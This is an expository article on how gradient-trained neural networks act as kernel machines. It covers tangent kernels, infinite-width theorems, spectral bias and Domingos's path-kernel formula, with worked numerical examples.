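# Neural networks as kernel machines: the similarity by which gradient-trained models extend what they learned

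## Kernels, gradients and how a trained network treats a new case

A kernel machine is a model that stores its training examples. To make a prediction, it scores how similar a new input is to each example and adds up their influence, with more similar examples counting for more. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights). Training gradually adjusts those numbers until the formula gives the right outputs on the training examples, and the finished network keeps no list of those examples. A group of theorems nevertheless shows that a network trained by gradient descent, the standard method, extends what it learned to new inputs through a similarity function derived from its own gradients. The theorems differ considerably in how much they assume and how much they prove.

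The connection between kernels and gradient training bears on what decides the label when a network meets a case unlike the examples it learned from. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 post explaining this theory, opens with a game-playing program that learns to reach a coin, which during training is always at the end of the level. If the coin is then moved, the program could go to the coin or to the old spot, and its training is equally consistent with either. The same post gives the example of a lion photographed in snow, which could be closer to a training picture of a husky in snow or to one of a lion in grass.

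A similarity function lets anyone compute how strongly each training example affects the network's prediction for a new case. This makes it a more definite proposal than the appealing idea that the network ends up with the simplest rule that fits, because "simple" is hard to define. According to the post, it can't mean the length of a computer program, since the parity function (is the number of ones in the input odd?) takes only a short program to write but is hard for networks to learn.

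### Kernels, kernel machines and kernel regression

Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, start their review from the same need. To label a new input x, they want a label that makes the pair resemble the training examples. Comparing labels is easy, since two labels are either identical or different. Comparing inputs takes a function, and the one they use is a kernel:

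K(x, x′) = Φ(x) · Φ(x′)

Here Φ(x) is the feature vector of x, a list of numbers that describes it, and the dot means the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. A kernel is therefore symmetric. It is also positive definite, which means that for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j is never negative. Hofmann and his co-authors show that the functions with these properties are exactly those that can be written as dot products of feature vectors. One can often compute K directly without writing out Φ(x), which may have infinitely many entries.

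The plain dot product of two inputs is a kernel. So is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, with σ setting how quickly it falls. The two kernels rank the same pairs of inputs differently by similarity. According to *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025), different kernels correspond to different notions of similarity, and nothing in the definition of a kernel makes one of them correct.

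A kernel machine is a model of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b

where the sum runs over the training examples, the weight aᵢ sets how much example i counts, and b is a constant. In the simplest version, which Hofmann and colleagues use as their introductory example, the model takes the average similarity of x to the positive examples, subtracts the average similarity to the negative ones, adds a constant, and reads the label off the sign.

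Kernel regression chooses the weights by least squares instead, with the kernel fixed beforehand. Write X for the list of training inputs and y for the column of their labels, and leave out the constant. The model must reproduce the labels, so the weights have to satisfy K(X, X)a = y, where K(X, X) is the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs (its name in the literature is the Gram matrix). Solving for a and substituting gives the prediction:

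f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

The first factor is a row of similarities between the new input and each training input, and the last is the labels. The inverse in the middle corrects for overlap among the training examples. Suppose there are two training examples, both labeled +1, each with similarity 1 to itself and c to the other. The formula gives each a weight of 1/(1 + c). This weight is 1 when the examples have nothing in common (c = 0) and falls to about 1/2 when they are near-duplicates (c close to 1), so two near-duplicates together count about as much as one example. If one training input is redundant given the others, the inverse does not exist. One can then either drop the redundant example or use a pseudo-inverse, which gives the same result when the labels are consistent.

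All of this takes the kernel as given. For most of the history of kernel methods, people chose the kernel by judgement or by trying several. Nobody chooses one for a neural network, so it has to come from somewhere else.

### The kernel inside gradient descent

Training starts from a loss, which is the sum of the model's error scores on the training examples. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each parameter and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the parameters follow a smooth path, an idealised process called gradient flow. Gradient flow simplifies the mathematics and is usually a fair approximation when the steps are small.

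Now take the model's output f(x) on a single input, and list its derivatives with respect to all the parameters θ. This list, ∇f(x), is the gradient of the output at x. It records which parameters the output on x is sensitive to, and in which direction. The tangent kernel is the dot product of two such lists:

Kₜ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

It is a kernel in the sense above, with the gradient as the feature vector. It has the subscript t because the gradients depend on the current parameters, which change during training. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it under that name and proved that it stays constant during training in infinitely wide networks.

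The equation behind the theorems follows in three lines, as Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, remarks. Let ℓ′ᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output on training example i. Gradient flow moves the parameters like this:

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

By the chain rule, the output on any input x, inside the training set or outside it, changes at the rate

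df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt

and putting the first line into the second gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ)

Correcting the model on one example changes its output on another in proportion to their gradient similarity. For the squared loss ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², the factor ℓ′ᵢ is the residual, the model's current error on example i. If the output on xᵢ is too low, training raises it, and also raises the output on every input whose gradient points in a similar direction. The output doesn't change on inputs whose gradients are at right angles to that of xᵢ, and it falls on inputs where the dot product is negative. Once the model fits an example, its residual is zero and the example no longer changes the model.

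Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, arrive at the same quantity by defining the similarity of two inputs as the effect that a training step on one has on the other. If a minimal change of parameters raises the output at x by a small amount ε, the output at x′ changes by ε K(x, x′)/K(x, x), up to terms of order ε². They wanted to understand a surprising practical result. They had trained a network to align building maps with satellite photographs, using badly aligned training labels, and over three rounds of training and re-aligning the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. They explain this by the errors in the labels of similar inputs averaging out. The equation makes this plausible, because training on one example also changes the outputs for examples with similar gradients, so no single bad label determines the output for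 its input.

The derivation requires only that the model be differentiable and the steps small. It holds for any number of layers and any network size, whether or not the network's internal representations are changing. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that interprets the tangent kernel as a model-specific similarity measure, notes that its equations hold without assuming that the kernel stays constant.

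However, the equation describes only one instant of training. To get the finished model, one has to add up the changes from every instant, and the kernel can be different at each. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), gradient similarities showed a mixed pattern across classes at the start of training, but by the end they were high between inputs with the same label and low between inputs with different labels. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, adds up the changes for the general case and writes the result as a weighted sum over training examples. The sum is much easier if the kernel stays constant. Then, for the squared loss and a model whose outputs start at zero, training to the end gives exactly the kernel regression formula, with the tangent kernel in place of the hand-picked one.

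### Two cues, one training set, two concepts

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how much can hang on this kernel. Each input has two cues, x₁ and x₂. They might be the shape of an object and its texture, each coded as +1 or −1. Training contains two examples: (1, 1) with label +1, and (−1, −1) with label −1. The cues always agree, so the examples leave open which of them defines the category. The model is

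f(x) = a w₁x₁ + b w₂x₂

with the squared loss. Training adjusts w₁ and w₂, starting from zero, while a and b are constants that the designer sets beforehand.

The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is (a x₁, b x₂). The weights themselves do not appear in it, so the tangent kernel stays constant throughout training:

K(x, x′) = a²x₁x₁′ + b²x₂x₂′

The constants enter as squares. Doubling a makes the first cue count four times as much in the similarity of two inputs.

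Now follow the one-step equation. Let s be the output on (1, 1). By symmetry the output on (−1, −1) is −s, and the two examples push in the same direction. Adding their contributions gives

ds/dt = 2(1 − s)(a² + b²)

so s climbs from 0 to 1 and the model ends with a perfect fit. The case of interest is (1, −1), where the cues conflict. Its similarity to (1, 1) is a² − b² and its similarity to (−1, −1) is b² − a². Call the output there c. Then

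dc/dt = 2(1 − s)(a² − b²)

At every moment c moves at a fixed multiple of the speed of s. When s reaches 1, the output on the conflicting case is

f(1, −1) = (a² − b²)/(a² + b²)

Kernel regression gives the same number without following the path. The second training input is the first with its signs reversed, so K(X, X) has no inverse, but the first example is enough. Since y₁ = 1, K(x, x₁)K(x₁, x₁)⁻¹y₁ is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²). This is also the influence ratio that Charpiat and colleagues define, the share of a correction on (1, 1) that reaches (1, −1).

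| Setting | Learned function | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (−1, −1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 1 | 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |
| a = 1, b = 2 | 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ | +1 | −1 | −0.6 |

With a = 2 and b = 1, the model follows the first cue and puts the conflicting case in the positive class. With the constants swapped, it puts the case in the negative class. Both settings fit the training data perfectly and can express the same functions, since either can produce any combination of x₁ and x₂ with suitable weights. The difference in predictions comes from how the designer wrote the functions down. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the tangent kernel depends on the network's parameterization as well as its current parameters. The choice of a and b can be just a choice of units, such as recording one cue in centimetres and the other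 in inches.

The result also holds for steps of finite size. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that for a linear model with a loss such as squared error, gradient descent that reaches a perfect fit reaches the one closest to its starting weights, whatever the step size. Here the perfect fits form the line a w₁ + b w₂ = 1, and the point on it nearest to zero is (a, b)/(a² + b²), which gives the functions in the table. Gradient descent with momentum reaches the same point if the weights start at zero. With the logistic loss, common in classification, the weights grow without limit, but their ratio converges to the same value, so the sign on the conflicting case is unchanged.

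The starting weights also matter. If a = 2 and b = 1 as before but the weights start at (0, 1), the model already computes x₂. It fits both examples, so it has no error to correct, and it outputs −1 on the conflicting case. The kernel governs how corrections spread, and those corrections are added to the function the model computed before training.

In this model, the kernel affects the learned function only where the training examples leave it undetermined, so more data can also remove the kernel's influence. For example, if (1, −1) with label +1 is added to the training set, training ends at f(x) = x₁ whenever a and b are both nonzero.

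Real image models show a comparable pattern. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports tests with seven image representations, kept frozen while a classifier on top learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The experimenters added a texture cue and varied how often it matched the class. When the texture always matched the class, the classifiers followed texture on 85.5% of test images where texture and object disagreed, and followed the object on 11.4%. When the texture matched the class three quarters of the time, they still followed texture on 29.3% of these images, but followed the object on 44.9%.

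Counterexamples are not always enough in a nonlinear network. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built datasets from two cues. They separately varied how well each cue predicts the label and how strongly it shows in the input, which they call its availability. Scaling up a cue to make it more available is the same operation as raising a or b. In one experiment, the cues were the colours of a circle and a square, and enlarging a shape made its colour more available. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour even when that colour predicted the label less reliably.

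Their linear models, by contrast, were nearly unbiased. This is consistent with the two-cue example, because the cues in their data sometimes disagree during training, and those examples determine the linear model just as (1, −1) did above. The bias returned when they added a layer of nonlinear units. They trace the bias to the kernel of a very wide two-layer network, where, under some simplifying approximations, the more available of two equally predictive cues always has the larger effect.

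### What kinds of evidence bear on larger networks

The two-cue model has a constant kernel with two terms, whereas a practical network's kernel changes during training and has one term for each parameter. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the same account still holds for practical networks.

Theorems can establish what must happen for every dataset, and why, but only under their assumptions, and the most complete ones assume infinitely wide networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, value such solvable cases for the mechanisms they reveal. They also warn that models with a frozen kernel miss the way ordinary networks learn features, and so often overstate how many examples a task needs. Experiments on small networks and image classifiers can measure how ordinary networks differ from kernel machines by training both on the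 same data and comparing their answers on new inputs, but the results are established only for the architectures and datasets tested. Observational studies of large language models cover systems people actually use, but researchers mostly have to study the model as it is, often with an approximate kernel, and a match between gradient similarity and behaviour may have more than one cause.

The settings a = 2, b = 1 and a = 1, b = 2 fit the same examples equally well, and measuring either model further would not show which one has the category right. That is a question for conceptual argument, because the answer depends on what the category is for, or on what the person who chose the examples meant by them.

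## Theorems about infinitely wide networks

The two-cue model has a constant tangent kernel because its output is linear in the weights that training adjusts. An ordinary network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of another, so its kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that this change shrinks to zero as the network gets wider, if the weights are scaled in a particular way. In the limit, the tangent kernel, called the infinite-width NTK, stays constant during training and is the same for every random starting point.

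### Why a wide network's kernel stays put

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ · x)

Unit j computes a weighted sum of the input, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by a weight vⱼ. The number of units, m, is the width. The network's output is the sum of the m units' contributions, multiplied by a scaling factor of 1/√m. The starting weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The contributions therefore start with random signs and their sum is about √m in size, which the scaling factor reduces to about 1.

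Taking derivatives with respect to every vⱼ and wⱼ gives the tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σⱼ [σ(wⱼ·x) σ(wⱼ·x′) + vⱼ² σ′(wⱼ·x) σ′(wⱼ·x′) (x·x′)]

This is an average over hidden units. With random weights, each unit's term is an independent random number from the same distribution, so by the law of large numbers the average approaches its expected value as the number of units m grows. The first theorem of Jacot and his co-authors extends this argument to deep networks by widening the layers one after another. The kernel of the untrained network then converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights.

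Their second theorem is that training leaves the kernel at its starting value, because each weight in a wide network has to move only slightly. In a network with m hidden units, the derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is about 1/√m. If m weights each move a distance d in the helpful direction, the output on an example changes by about m × d × 1/√m, which is d√m, so d only has to be about 1/√m to change the output by about 1. With 10,000 hidden units, each weight moves by about 0.01 from a starting size of about 1. These movements add up to the full change in the output, but each term in the kernel changes by only a similarly small fraction, and so does their average.

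The second theorem assumes gradient flow and a smooth σ with a bounded second derivative. It covers any period of training over which the total size of the corrections stays bounded. The squared loss meets this condition because the errors shrink. The smoothness assumption excludes the most common nonlinearity, the ReLU, max(0, z), because it has a kink at zero. Jacot and colleagues thought the assumption was probably unnecessary.

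When a ReLU unit switches on or off during training, σ′ changes abruptly, which could make the kernel drift. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, count these switches in a network with one hidden layer of m units that trains only its biases, the constants added to each unit's sum. Each bias moves by about 1/√m, so only the roughly √m units whose sums started within about that distance of zero can switch. Wider networks therefore have more switches, but the kernel averages over all m units, so its drift falls as 1/√m.

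Jacot and colleagues also compared depth-four networks with widths of 500 and 10,000. After 200 training steps, the narrower network's kernel had visibly grown, while the wider network's kernel was almost unchanged.

### From a constant kernel to kernel regression

If the gradients barely change, one can replace the network by its tangent at the starting parameters θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

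This linearized network is linear in its parameters but usually not in its input. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that wide networks stay close to their linearized versions during training. They assume the squared loss, hidden layers of equal width n, a learning rate below a set threshold, and a limiting kernel whose matrix of similarities between training inputs is invertible. Under these assumptions, with probability close to 1, the gap between the two models at any input of length at most 1 is of order 1/√n throughout training, however long it lasts.

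Their measurements fit the count above. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the middle layers, where the change is spread over about n² weights. The change in the kernel also fell roughly as 1/n, faster than the theorem guarantees.

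Lee and colleagues found good agreement in more realistic settings too. They trained a wide residual network (an image network with shortcuts between layers) and its linearization on all of CIFAR-10, and the two matched closely. The difference between them shrank with width but grew with the number of training examples. With the cross-entropy loss, some outputs kept growing instead of settling at a target, and any gap that had already opened between the two models widened late in training.

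In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved that the link between a constant kernel and kernel regression holds approximately for finite networks trained to the end with the squared loss. They take a ReLU network with hidden layers of equal width and multiply its output by a small constant, so that the untrained network outputs almost zero. For a fixed test input of length 1 and a tolerance ε, the trained network's prediction is, with high probability, within ε of the kernel regression prediction with the infinite-width NTK as K. The width must exceed a polynomial in the number of examples, the depth, 1/ε and the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of K(X, X). The guarantee is for one test input at a time, but it extends to any finite list of them. The earlier result by Jacot and colleagues covered only the limit as the widths go to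 infinity, over a bounded training time.

This is the most literal sense in which a neural network is a kernel machine, and anyone can compute the similarities without training a network.

### The similarity of a two-layer ReLU network

For one hidden layer of ReLU units, the expected value in the kernel has a closed form. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, give it for a network with the scaling √(2/m):

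K(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ k(u)

k(u) = [2u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π

Here u is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. The term π − arccos u comes from the chance that a random unit is active on both inputs, which is (π − arccos u)/2π. For inputs of length 1, the similarity is 2 when they point the same way, 1/π (about 0.32) at right angles, and 0 in opposite directions.

In this example, all vectors have length 1. One training vector is at 0 degrees with label +1, and the other is at 90 degrees with label −1. The test vector is at 30 degrees.

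| Pair | Angle | u | k(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either training vector with itself | 0° | 1 | 2 |
| The two training vectors | 90° | 0 | 0.318 |
| Test vector and the +1 example | 30° | 0.866 | 1.603 |
| Test vector and the −1 example | 60° | 0.5 | 0.942 |

The weights have to reproduce the labels, so 2a₁ + 0.318a₂ = 1 and 0.318a₁ + 2a₂ = −1. The solution is a₁ = 1/(2 − 0.318) = 0.595 and a₂ = −0.595. The prediction is

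0.595 × (1.603 − 0.942) ≈ 0.39

The network puts the test vector in the positive class, with a fairly weak output. A Gaussian kernel on the same data gives 0.46 with σ = 0.5 and 0.12 with σ = 0.25, so the strength of the prediction depends on the kernel. The sign doesn't depend on the kernel here, because any kernel that decreases with the angle gives more weight to the nearer of two equally weighted examples. With more examples, two kernels can give different labels if several distant examples together outweigh a near one under one kernel but not the other. Because of the factor ‖x‖, doubling the length of the test vector doubles the network's output.

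### Learning speed, eigenvalue by eigenvalue

With a constant kernel and the squared loss, the training equation has an exact solution. Let r be the list of residuals on the training examples. It obeys

dr/dt = −K(X, X) r

An eigenvector of K(X, X) is a pattern of values over the training examples that the table only rescales, by a factor λ, its eigenvalue. Along such a pattern the equation reduces to dr/dt = −λr, so that part of the error is r(0)e^(−λt). Any list of labels is a sum of these patterns, and training removes the error in each at its own rate, without interaction between them. On an arbitrary input, the output at time t is

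f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ (1 − e^(−λᵢt)) cᵢ φᵢ(x)

where cᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the initial error y − f₀(X), and φᵢ(x) = K(x, X)vᵢ/λᵢ extends the pattern vᵢ from the training examples to every input. As the amount of training data grows, these extended patterns approach the eigenfunctions of the kernel. The formula makes learning and extension a single process: while the network fits a pattern on the training examples, it adds the same pattern's extension everywhere else.

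In the two-vector example, the pattern of equal labels has eigenvalue 2 + 0.318 = 2.32, and the pattern of opposite labels has eigenvalue 2 − 0.318 = 1.68. If the training vectors are 10 degrees apart instead of 90, the eigenvalues become 3.92 and 0.085, and the network takes about 20 times as long to learn opposite labels. Patterns that give different values to inputs with high similarity have small eigenvalues. A function is smooth relative to the kernel if it varies little between such inputs.

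Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel's three largest eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits: 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue is almost constant across the images, and error along it halves in about 15 units of training time, against about 640 for the second pattern. They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the starting function only by the second pattern. Wider networks stayed closer to the path predicted for infinite width, while narrower ones converged faster, which the researchers attribute to the kernel growing during training.

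When the inputs are evenly spread around a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues calculated in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) that the eigenvalue of a wave with k cycles around the circle falls as 1/k², so the time to learn it should grow as k². They measured exponents of 2.15 and 1.94 in two shallow networks, 1.94 in a network with five hidden layers, and 2.11 in a residual network with ten. In a separate demonstration, a network learning the sum of two waves fitted the one with frequency 4 after 50 passes through the data and the one with frequency 14 after about 22,000. The k² rule predicts a factor of only about 12, so this demonstration is better evidence that higher frequencies take longer to learn than that the time grows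 as k².

The preference for low frequencies is steeper in higher dimensions. For inputs of length 1 in d dimensions, Bietti and Mairal proved that the two-layer kernel's nonzero eigenvalues eventually fall as 1/k^d, where k is the frequency. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) reports the same rate in numerical tests on deeper networks. In ten dimensions, doubling a high frequency lowers its eigenvalue about a thousandfold. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proves that low frequencies also need fewer training examples and narrower networks. Depth weakens the preference at the low end. The kernel calculated in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) implies that a deep network, unlike a shallow one, learns frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5.

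This ordering helps explain how networks can learn from data with some wrong labels. Basri and colleagues trained an image network on digits after randomly changing half the labels. Accuracy on correctly labeled test images first rose sharply, then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels. Random errors vary between similar inputs, so most of their content lies in patterns with small eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues give this as a reason to stop training early.

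The same ordering affects how a network fills a gap in its data. In another demonstration by Basri and colleagues, a deep network followed a slow wave across a stretch with no training points. A more direct curve would also have joined the two sides, but it contains some high frequencies, even though it looks simpler.

The sine waves depend on the inputs being evenly spread. *Spectral methods* (2026) therefore says the kernel account explains this bias "for certain situations". *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) predicts that the bias will be strongest with smooth nonlinearities and small learning rates, and reports smooth outputs from small networks trained that way. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* concludes that the theory gives a mathematically precise simplicity preference but does not yet explain much about alignment, because nobody knows how to express an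 abstract property such as deceptiveness in terms of the kernel's eigenfunctions.

### The kernel as a prior, and a second kernel

Kernel regression also has a Bayesian interpretation. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and a kernel can specify how strongly those values vary together. If we start with such a distribution over functions (a prior) with mean zero and average only the functions that pass through the training labels, we get exactly the kernel regression prediction. Jacot and colleagues point out that the regression term in the trained network's output is therefore the most probable function given the labels, under a Gaussian prior whose covariance is the NTK. In this interpretation, K(x, x′) measures how strongly we expect the labels of x and x′ to agree before we see any labels.

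The NTK is easy to confuse with a second kernel, the output kernel. An untrained network with random weights is a random function, and in the infinite-width limit it is a Gaussian process. The output kernel is the covariance of this process, the average of f(x)f(x′) over random starting weights, whereas the NTK is the average dot product of the gradients. Arora and colleagues explain that training only the last layer of a very wide network amounts to kernel regression with the output kernel, while training all the layers amounts to kernel regression with the NTK.

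For the two-layer ReLU network, the output kernel at unit length is

k₁(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π

and the NTK is k₁(u) plus u(π − arccos u)/π, which comes from training the first layer. This extra term makes the similarity fall off more sharply around each input. At a small angle δ, in radians, the output kernel drops by about δ²/2, but the NTK drops by about δ/π. Bietti and Mairal describe the result as a trade-off. The NTK's eigenvalues fall more slowly with frequency, so full training fits fine detail more readily, but the kernel then gives a weaker guarantee that nearby inputs get nearby outputs.

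The Bayesian reading gives the right average prediction but not the right spread between networks. Lee and colleagues show that fully trained networks are not, in general, samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model, because the starting function varies according to one kernel and corrections spread according to the other. In the two-vector example, if the designer does not shrink the starting output, the trained network outputs 0.39 plus whatever remains of its starting function at the test vector. This remainder has a standard deviation of about 0.32, calculated from the two kernels, so about one network in nine would put the test vector in the negative class, even with the same architecture, data and training. Bayesian inference with the NTK as the prior's kernel would give the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.69.

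With the output kernel as the prior, the answer is 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.32, almost the same as for the trained networks. The two calculations do not always agree this closely. Lee and colleagues saw a noticeable difference between them in networks of width 8,192 with three hidden layers. The small multiplier in Arora and colleagues' theorem removes the remainder, and averaging the predictions of many networks has a similar effect.

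### A similarity fixed before any label

The formula for k(u) contains no labels, which enter the prediction only through y. The architecture and the distribution of starting weights determine the kernel. Swapping the labels of the two training vectors reverses the signs of the weights on the examples and changes the prediction to −0.39, but every similarity stays the same. A network in this limit uses the same similarity for every task. If it sorts the same pictures first by animal and then by background, it extends both classifications with the same kernel, and only the weights on the examples differ.

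The choice of architecture therefore matters more than it may seem. Xiao and Pennington (2022), in *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning*, consider fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives every output of the layer before. The kernel of such a network depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them. Applying the same rotation to every image's vector of pixel values therefore leaves the kernel's predictions unchanged, even though it makes the pictures look like noise. The symmetry also holds at finite width if the starting weights are normally distributed, in the sense that training on the rotated images gives the same distribution of predictions. Convolution applies one small filter across the whole image, and pooling averages the results over positions. A network with both keeps only a much smaller symmetry, in which the same rotation acts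 on the colour values of every pixel. By choosing this architecture, the designer builds an assumption about what makes pictures alike into the kernel before training.

Without biases, the two-layer ReLU kernel cannot learn odd frequencies from 3 upwards, because their eigenvalues are exactly zero. Basri and colleagues fitted such a network to 51 points from a wave with three cycles, training only its second layer. The network fit every point but interpolated poorly between them, because it could build the curve only from even frequencies. Adding biases makes the odd frequencies learnable at rates similar to the even ones.

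For inputs of equal length, depth does not give an infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU network a richer class of functions than an old hand-picked kernel has. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) proves that the deep network's kernel has the same function space as the Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖), which depends only on the distance between inputs. The two kernels can still make different predictions, because their eigenvalues can differ in size.

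### Where the theorems stop

The theorems are proved for networks far wider than those used in practice. Basri and colleagues restate a convergence theorem for two-layer networks in which the sufficient width grows with the seventh power of the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples that is 10²¹ units, before the other factors. Arora and colleagues give a milder condition for the kernel of an untrained network to be close to its limit, but the sufficient width still grows with the sixth power of the depth, so doubling the depth multiplies it by about 64. These conditions are probably far from necessary, since Lee and colleagues found close agreement at widths of one or two thousand. For networks of practical size, the evidence therefore has to come from experiments, and some are less favourable. On CIFAR-10, the exact kernels were 5 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the corresponding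 finite networks.

The theorems also require the depth to stay small relative to the width. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, let the width go to infinity first and then increase the depth. The kernel approaches a trivial one in which the similarity between two distinct inputs depends only on their lengths, so it gives no information about which training examples are relevant to a new case. In their tests on handwritten digits at depth 30, both the linearized network and the actual network, trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, learned when the variances of the starting weights were chosen carefully, and neither learned with other choices. At depth 300, the linearized network reached only about 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten digits, but the actual network still learned with carefully chosen variances.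 The infinite-width kernel therefore does not fully describe how very deep networks learn in practice.

The kernel stays constant because of the factor 1/√m as well as the width. Lee and colleagues show that the usual way of setting up networks, without the explicit factor, gives the same result if the learning rate shrinks suitably with width. Other scalings have different limits. If the output is divided by m instead, each weight's derivative is about 1/m, so moving m weights a distance d each changes the output by about m × d × 1/m = d. To change the output by 1, the weights have to move by about 1, which is comparable to their starting size, however wide the network is. The hidden units then change substantially during training, and the tangent kernel changes with them.

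## Formulas that write a trained model as a sum over its training examples

When the tangent kernel changes during training, kernel regression no longer gives the finished network's predictions. The one-step learning equation still holds at every instant, so its effects can be added up over the whole of training. Domingos did this in 2020 for models of any size and architecture, and concluded that they are all approximately kernel machines. His calculation is short and, apart from one division, correct, but his conclusion is much more doubtful.

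### Adding up the one-step equation

Integrating the one-step equation, df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ), with ℓ′ᵢ the loss derivative for example i, from the start of training to time T gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓ′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

The trained model's output at an input x is its starting output at x plus one term for each training example. An example contributes most during the parts of training when the model's error on it is large and the model's gradient at that example is similar to its gradient at x.

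This does not yet look like a kernel machine, because the error and the similarity both vary under the integral. To separate them, Domingos defines the path kernel, which is the tangent kernel added up over training:

K_path(x, x′) = ∫ Kₜ(x, x′) dt

He then multiplies and divides each term by it. The result is

f_T(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K_path(x, xᵢ) + b

with b = f₀(x) and

aᵢ = −∫ ℓ′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

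The coefficient aᵢ is an average of −ℓ′ᵢ over training, weighted by how similar example i was to x at each moment. The path kernel is symmetric and positive definite because it is a sum of kernels. The theorem assumes that the model and the loss are differentiable and that the training steps are infinitely small. The paper's title includes the word "approximately" because real steps are finite.

In the two-cue model, the tangent kernel is constant, so the path kernel is T times the tangent kernel and each coefficient is the same for every x. The path kernel keeps growing even after the model has fitted the data and stopped changing, while the coefficients shrink to compensate.

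Domingos integrates the equation for the parameters to get θ_T = θ₀ − Σᵢ ∫ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) dt, and concludes that the change in the weights is a superposition of the training examples, each represented by its gradients. He thinks this makes networks much easier to interpret, because the path kernel defines the space in which to look for the training examples behind a prediction. He also thinks deep learning relies on predefined features, the gradients of a function that the designer chose, and that gradient descent only selects among them, so he doubts that it works by discovering new representations. He expects networks to be brittle, because kernel methods in high-dimensional spaces tend to get worse quickly as a new input moves away from the nearest training example.

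### How much the formula rules out

In a remark after the theorem, Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients and the constant depend on x. He still compares the coefficients to the example weights of an ordinary kernel machine, which do not depend on x. This difference matters because if the coefficients may vary with x, any function g can be written in this form, using any kernel that is never zero. With the Gaussian kernel, for example, one can set a₁(x) = g(x)/K(x, x₁) and every other coefficient to zero, and the sum equals g(x) everywhere. Any information about the trained model must therefore come from how training produced the coefficients and the kernel.

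The division causes a further problem, because gradient similarities can be negative and their integral can vanish. A model with a single parameter w shows this exactly. Suppose that its output on the only training example is w, that the label is 1, and that w starts at 0. Its output on a new input is

h(w) = w − (3/2)w² + (2/3)w³

With the squared loss, dw/dt = 1 − w, so w rises from 0 to 1. The tangent kernel between the new input and the example is h′(w) = (1 − w)(1 − 2w), which is positive until w reaches 1/2 and negative afterwards. Since dt = dw/(1 − w), the path kernel over all of training is the integral of 1 − 2w from 0 to 1, which is zero. But the output on the new input moves from 0 to h(1) = 1/6. The only training example caused all of that change, but its path-kernel similarity to the new input is zero, so the coefficient would have to be 1/6 divided by 0.

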